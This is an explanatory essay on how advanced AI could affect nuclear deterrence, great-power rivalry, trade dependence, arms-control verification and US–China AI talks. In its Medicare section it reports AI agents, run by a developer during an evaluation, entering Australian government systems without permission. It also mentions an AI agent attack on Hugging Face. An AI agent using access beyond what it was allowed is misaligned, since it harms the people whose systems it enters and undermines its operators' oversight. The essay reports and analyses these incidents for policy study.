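Missiles on trucks seem easier for AI to find, because satellites and other sensors already collect more data than human analysts can study. But a defender can hide them cheaply by building decoys, covering roads with netting or moving the trucks under cloud, none of which requires good AI.

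Missile defence would have less than half an hour to track and hit perhaps hundreds of warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but rivals can disguise their decoys and mislead the AI during missile tests. Winter-Levy says the United States may spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

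An attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. The US command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Even destroying a government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a counterattack if its leaders were dead.

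### What AI has hacked so far

Hacking is the most uncertain of these threats, because AI is quickly getting better at it and nobody knows whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a real company.

A nuclear command network is a much harder target. The attacker would have to break into many different systems, some of which barely use computers, and disable them all at once. It could not practise on the real networks, and a defender that discovered the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin.

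Nobody has publicly shown that AI can do all this. A more limited attack could still be dangerous if it delayed a response or made early-warning data unreliable during a crisis. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks AI is unlikely to hack early-warning systems outright, but points out that Anthropic's Mythos model can find software vulnerabilities, an ability that might help an attacker confuse those systems.

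### Could a large lead in AI be enough?

Pimpale mainly argues that the expense of countering nuclear forces protects them more than physics does. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford vast numbers of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, while its rivals still paid the old prices for missiles and submarines.

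His own figures suggest that this would be harder than he implies. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. Cutting the interceptor's cost tenfold would only make the two equal. Defence becomes clearly cheaper when the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. He also examines the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI did all that work for nothing, costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their present level. Further reductions would require savings in factories and materials.

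Pimpale's concern about timing is stronger. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If AI revealed a weakness in the design, a replacement could take a decade. Decoys and extra missiles would be quicker, but they might not fix the weakness. However, a long lead in AI is far from certain. An article in Lawfare points out that new weapons have usually spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and predicts that AI will spread faster still.

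### Two possible worlds

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) disputes the popular idea that whoever wins the race to AGI will rule the world. It uses OpenAI's definition of AGI, highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and considers two possibilities.

If nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race still could not safely invade a country that could destroy its cities, even with the best drones, missiles and hackers. It could win smaller wars elsewhere, because a nuclear threat is believable only when a country's vital interests are at stake. This is why American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect that if China won the race, the United States could still defend its own territory but no longer police the rest of the world.

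If AGI breaks deterrence, countries that fear losing their weapons will take desperate measures to keep them usable. They might let more people order a launch, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. A weak state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. Each of these measures makes an accidental nuclear war more likely, whichever country is ahead.

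This is a good answer to anyone who treats winning the race as a guarantee of safety, but there are many outcomes between the two possibilities. Deterrence could weaken without disappearing, as in the row of the table where a strike has a 35% chance of success, and neither side would know the true figure. Countries may also take Goldstein and Salib's desperate measures because of what they believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. Who won might also matter a great deal. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union, but another government might have behaved differently.

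Even if nuclear deterrence holds, it would protect most of the world much less, because only nine states have nuclear weapons. The rest depend on allies, their own armies and the ban on conquest. An ally's promise to risk nuclear war for them could become harder to believe if that ally was losing every smaller contest. A stronger power could also advance in steps too small to justify a nuclear response, a tactic that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers as a way around deterrence.

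### Why a falling power might strike first

Another assumption of the international order is that power shifts slowly. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely offer its rival a fair deal, but it cannot guarantee that it will keep it once it is stronger.

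Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 points in total, of which 5 come in the next year and 50 in the next decade. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now and will have a 20% chance once its rival has pulled ahead. It would lose 10 points by fighting, so a war now is worth 40 points to it on average.

Attacking now is worth 40 points to the declining state. If its rival needs a decade to pull ahead, the rival can keep the peace by letting it hold the territory until then, which is worth 50. If the rival needs only a year, the declining state can get at most 5 points before the balance shifts. After that, its threat of war would be worth 9 (20% of the remaining 95, minus 10 for the losses from fighting), so waiting is worth 14 in total. The total change in power is the same in both cases, and war is attractive in the second only because the change is faster.

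Nuclear retaliation reverses this. If fighting cost 60 points instead of 10, a war now would be worth minus 10, which is worse than even a bad peace. This fits the historical record reasonably well. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. No country has started an all-out war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from getting stronger.

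AI might shift power faster than nuclear programmes did, but armies, like other organisations, are slow to put new technology to use, which gives rivals time to adjust. The danger is greatest if leaders believe AI will remove this delay.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a US race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that rival governments know this. If so, those governments have good reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike that they hope will not lead to nuclear war. The United States could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could hide a huge project, or if the race was so close that rivals still hoped to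 win. A close race would leave no time for safety. In a war game the paper cites, countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures, which contradicts their explanation.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

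The result depends heavily on how attractive it is to race alone. If that were worth 9 points instead of 2, a country would hold back only if it were at least 50% confident that its rival would too. Above 10 points, it would race whatever its rival did. A government that expects to win and to keep control of its AI may well value racing alone that highly. The argument is most convincing for governments that take seriously both the risk of war and the risk of losing control.

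### Threatening to sabotage each other

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose a stable system based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would watch each other's AI projects and respond to dangerous ones with increasingly severe measures, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to race ahead. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on prevention, because retaliation might be impossible once a rival had superintelligence.

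The threat is physically plausible. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that security at most AI companies is poor.

Knowing when to act is much harder. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that needed far less computing power than rival American models, and senior US officials said it had surprised them. A state that misses such an advance may respond too late. It may also start an unnecessary conflict if it mistakes an ordinary cloud-computing project for an attempt to build superintelligence.

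Hendrycks and Khoja want states to treat fully automated AI research as the clearest warning sign. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most forecasts. Even at that pace, if companies automate their research gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there may be no obvious moment when it becomes fully automated.

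Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, raise another objection. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, and it would lose about the same if it ignored the threat and its rival sabotaged the project, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still slow the project down, make it more expensive and push it towards safer methods. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it is weaker than the claim that the threat prevents a race.

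A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. States could carry out the most severe threats of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) only if they were confident that the victim would not respond with nuclear weapons. Covert cyberattacks carry less of this risk but do less lasting damage. No state has openly adopted MAIM, so the claim that it would keep the peace is conjecture.

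*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that a country prepare to survive a rival's breakthrough instead of preventing it. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons. Unlike sabotage, this strategy doesn't require anyone to judge correctly how close a rival is to superintelligence. A country that can ride out a rival's temporary lead also has less reason to attack first. The strategy would fail if the first AGI gave its owner overwhelming power at once.

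### When machines do the fighting

In 1795, the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that people who have to fight and pay for wars will hesitate to start them. Evidence from American public opinion partly supports this. The political scientist John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. On that pattern, support falls as much when casualties rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 10,000 to 100,000. If machines prevented the first thousand casualties, they could remove much of the early pressure to end a war.

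Voters' support for a war depends on more than casualties. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler found that Americans tolerate more deaths when they expect to win. In a survey experiment by Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky, support for a war fell if it would require a draft, mostly among people the draft would affect. This is good experimental evidence that personal risk makes people more cautious about war, at least in surveys.

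Remote warfare has already weakened one legal check. American law requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. When the bombing of Libya, which used both drones and piloted aircraft, passed that limit in 2011, the Obama administration said the law did not apply, partly because there were no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties.

Drones can also make a crisis less dangerous. In June 2019, Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft. President Trump approved a strike in response, then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate. In war games run by Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security professionals also responded less aggressively to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Drones may therefore make small conflicts easier to start but also easier to contain.

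Nobody has yet fought a large war with machines alone. Russia and Ukraine both use enormous numbers of drones, and hundreds of thousands of their soldiers have still been killed or wounded. Replacing soldiers with machines would not make war against a nuclear power safe for voters, because missiles that survived a first strike could still reach their cities. Machines weaken the restraint on war most when the other country cannot strike back.

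## Will states still need each other and be able to check each other?

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they rely more on trade and shared rules to restrain stronger countries. AI is unlikely to end the gains from trade, but a country far ahead in AI might need its partners much less than they need it. That has not happened yet, because the leading AI powers still depend on foreign chips, machines and minerals. Checking what other countries do with AI is already difficult. When an American company's AI agent entered an Australian government system in June 2026, Australia found out only because the company reported it 12 weeks later.

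### Trade with a much richer country

*AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, extends the argument about workers' leverage to countries. If AI made one country overwhelmingly productive, that country would gain less from trade and have less reason to keep the rules that make trade possible. The essay contrasts maritime powers, which depend on trade, with continental powers, which try to be self-sufficient. It calls its argument fairly speculative.

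The essay also claims that a huge lead in productivity would erode other countries' comparative advantages. That is not quite right. A country has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make while giving up less of other goods than its trading partners would, so even a country that is worse at making everything has one.

Suppose two countries have 100 workers each. A worker in the leading country can produce 4 machines or 4 tonnes of grain a year, while a worker in the other can produce 1 machine or 2 tonnes of grain. The leader is better at both, but it gives up one machine for each tonne of grain it grows, while its partner gives up only half a machine. If the leader swaps 100 machines for 150 tonnes of grain, it saves 50 machines, because growing the grain itself would have meant giving up 150. The partner saves 50 tonnes, a quarter of all it could grow.

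The table shows what the same swap is worth to the leader as AI makes its workers more productive.

| What each worker in the leading country can make | Machines the leader saves by trading | Savings as a share of all the machines it could make |
|---|---|---|
| 4 machines or 4 tonnes of grain | 50 | 12.5% |
| 40 machines or 40 tonnes | 50 | 1.25% |
| 400 machines or 400 tonnes | 50 | 0.125% |
| 40 machines or 4 tonnes | 1,400 | 35% |

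In the third row, the leader could stop trading and lose almost nothing, while its partner would still lose a quarter of its potential output. The leader's loss might be even smaller, because it would grow most of its own grain, so competition would push the price towards one machine per tonne and nearly all the benefit of trade would go to the partner. The leader's government might demand political concessions in return for continuing to trade.

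In the last row, AI improves only machine-making, so grain becomes more valuable to the leader and trade matters more than before. AI therefore weakens a leader's reasons to trade only if it also improves production of the goods the leader imports.

Even if trade mattered less, a leader might still keep the rules. In 1950, American imports were worth about 4% of GDP, compared with about 14% in recent years, yet the United States was building much of the postwar order because it wanted allies against the Soviet Union and remembered the trade wars of the 1930s. The economists Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare estimated in 2018 that the United States would lose only 2 to 8% of GDP if it stopped trading altogether. That estimate makes the essay's worry about trade plausible, but it is conjecture that a leader would therefore abandon the rules.

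### What the leaders still have to buy

The AI industry itself looks more like the last row of the table. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory they need. China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all its gallium, a metal used in some electronics.

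These goods are a small part of world trade by value, but their suppliers, like the workers who run a power grid, can do far more damage by stopping than their income suggests. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban until late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two countries' wider trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027, according to the same newspaper's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

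This dependence may last for years but probably not forever. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. AI could speed up such projects or help find substitute materials, although companies would still have to build the mines and factories.

A supplier is also not always free to use its leverage. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China.

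### Renting AI from abroad

Sovereign equality gives every state the same legal right to run its own affairs, but not the means to do so. A country whose tax office and hospitals run on rented American or Chinese AI keeps its seat at the United Nations, but the company that supplies the AI, or the government that regulates that company, could raise the price, change the model or cut off access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that such dependence would expose a country's economy, culture and politics to decisions made elsewhere.

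The damage would depend on which abilities the country had given up. Officials who lost a chatbot that helps them write letters could write the letters themselves, but a ministry that had dismissed the people who used to assess benefit claims might be unable to pay any claimants.

Governments already restrict access to AI chips. On November 16, 2026, the United States announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore take chips to Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can buy them, so it is easier for these countries to rent AI than to own it.

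Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that countries without their own frontier models will by default bear all the risks of AI and get few of its benefits. Tom Reed, introducing the interview, asks whether a country without access to the best AI could still be considered sovereign. Without economic leverage, it could do very little if a dominant power wanted its land or a military base. Leicht proposes that allied democracies build their own models for about $500 billion over four years. The annual cost would be less than 0.5% of the combined yearly output of the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea.

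A joint project may find money more easily than chips, which would probably still depend on American designs and Taiwanese factories. Downloading a freely available model would be cheaper, and nobody could switch it off from abroad. But these models are usually some months behind the best ones, and running them for a whole country also takes a lot of chips.

In *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter published through RAND, Ahmed and Chorev (2026) argue that AI won't free any country from dependence on others. Middle powers may fall further behind, while the leading countries will still need foreign resources and partners. Ahmed and Chorev advise countries to build strong national capacity and manage their dependence through cooperation. This advice is realistic for the Netherlands or Japan, which make things the AI industry can't do without, but less useful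 to a country that has nothing the leaders need.

Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* discusses whether whole countries could lose their leverage in this way. One reason it gives for hope is that people at risk of joining a permanent underclass still have political power, but they mostly have it only within their own country. If the same AI takes jobs in the United States and Brazil, only the American workers can vote against the US government that allowed it.

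### The agent in the Medicare portal

States can hold each other to rules only if they know who did what. On June 18, 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, an agent running on it opened non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the agent did not access any personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach in August, during a review prompted by an attack on Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a publicly available address.

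OpenAI's agents entered at least five Australian government websites, according to ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that Australia might not have discovered the Medicare breach without the company's email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

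A state is responsible under international law for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, according to the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. The official acts of soldiers, police and civil servants are attributable to their state, even if those officials exceed their orders. A private company's acts usually are not, unless the state directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own.

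There is no sign that the US government told OpenAI's agent to open the files, so a claim against the United States would probably fail at the first step. Australia could argue instead that the United States should have prevented the breach. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. But OpenAI did not notice the breach until August, so American officials could hardly have stopped it in June.

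Governments also disagree about whether opening non-sensitive files breaks international law. Britain, for example, does not accept that entering another state's computers without permission is unlawful in itself. If the Pentagon had been running the agent, attribution would have been simple, but Australia would still have had to show that the United States broke an obligation.

Australian law does not clearly cover the case either. The criminal code punishes a person who intentionally opens restricted data knowing they have no permission. An AI agent is not a person, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have known what it was doing. As of the October hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach was illegal.

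A company executive eventually answered to a committee of a foreign parliament. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, so Kwon flew to Sydney and apologised. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports Kwon's explanation that staff had contacted technical people instead of ministers because they had treated the breach as a technical matter. OpenAI reported a later breach to New South Wales within 48 hours. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to set a standard for its own "voluntary actions" and would support a mandatory disclosure law, which Australia is considering.

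Australia's parliament can regulate OpenAI, and the company wants to keep doing business there. A poorer country with less leverage might have received the same email but no apology in person.

Space law offers a stricter model. Under a 1972 convention, a state must pay for any damage on the ground caused by a satellite that it launched or that someone else launched from its territory, regardless of who owns the satellite or whether anyone was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million. A similar treaty for AI could make governments responsible for agents that companies run from their territory, which would also give them a reason to supervise those companies. But an agent is harder to trace to one state than a satellite launch, because it can run on rented computers in several countries, so states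 would first have to agree on which of them was responsible for it.

### How do you inspect software?

Arms control worked partly because missiles are large. Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines, and New START, a US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. A trained AI model is a set of files that can fit on a few hard drives, and a military may plan air strikes with the same model that a bank uses to answer customers.

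Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Civilian and military AI are so similar and closely connected that inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI recognisable, for instance through special hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would have a reason to join if members got government contracts and outsiders lost access to valuable markets.

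Existing military practice makes the proposal harder to carry out. The US defence department already uses Claude, which is also a civilian product, and armies buy commercial AI because it is good and cheap. A state that wanted to hide a military system could also leave off the watermark.

Inspectors might do better by counting chips. Training a model with 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in New York's AI safety law, would take about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days if each did 400 trillion calculations a second. The chips would use roughly 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes, which would make the site hard to hide.

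In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes how inspectors could check what such chips were doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The owner would keep records of every training run, and inspectors would test whether the recorded runs could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a large run.

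This would work best for the most advanced models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 1,400 in three years and fewer than 200 in five, few enough to fit in a single room. Inspectors could then monitor the most advanced models, but they could not stop others from secretly building models as capable as the best ones of a few years earlier.

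Monitoring chips also reveals little about how people use a finished model, which anyone can copy to another computer. Knowing where the chips are doesn't show who is using them either. A Chinese company can work from China using chips in a known data centre in Malaysia or Brazil, which is the problem America's November rule is meant to solve. Owners would also have to trust that inspection equipment on their chips was not spying on them, and inspectors would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it.

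States can still make agreements they cannot verify, but the record of such agreements is discouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while expanding a huge secret biological weapons programme. Nobody has yet tested chip monitoring in an agreement between rival states, so its reliability there is unknown.

### The US–China dialogue

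The first agreement on AI risks between the two leading powers in 2026 avoids most of these problems because it requires very little. On September 25, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to report incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The American one calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one calls them the "AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

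The announcement did not say which incidents the governments would report, what information they would share or when the channel would open, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different views on which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

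Triolo's rule, but not Chan's, would have covered the Medicare breach if it had happened between China and the United States. Neither rule would have led to a warning before August, because the company running the agent did not know about the breach. Triolo says both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

The channel would be most useful when an accident looks like an attack. If a Chinese company's AI agent shut down an American hospital during a crisis over Taiwan, American officials would have to judge quickly whether Beijing had ordered it. A prompt explanation from Beijing might help, but Beijing could give the same explanation after a deliberate attack, and officials could only learn whether it was true from the company's logs.

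On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new American chip rule followed six days later, and China threatened countermeasures.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise is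 broader if Bessent described it accurately, but neither country has a way to check whether the other keeps it.

The talks are also unlikely to produce a treaty with inspections soon. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

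Even a modest channel of communication works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but China declined.
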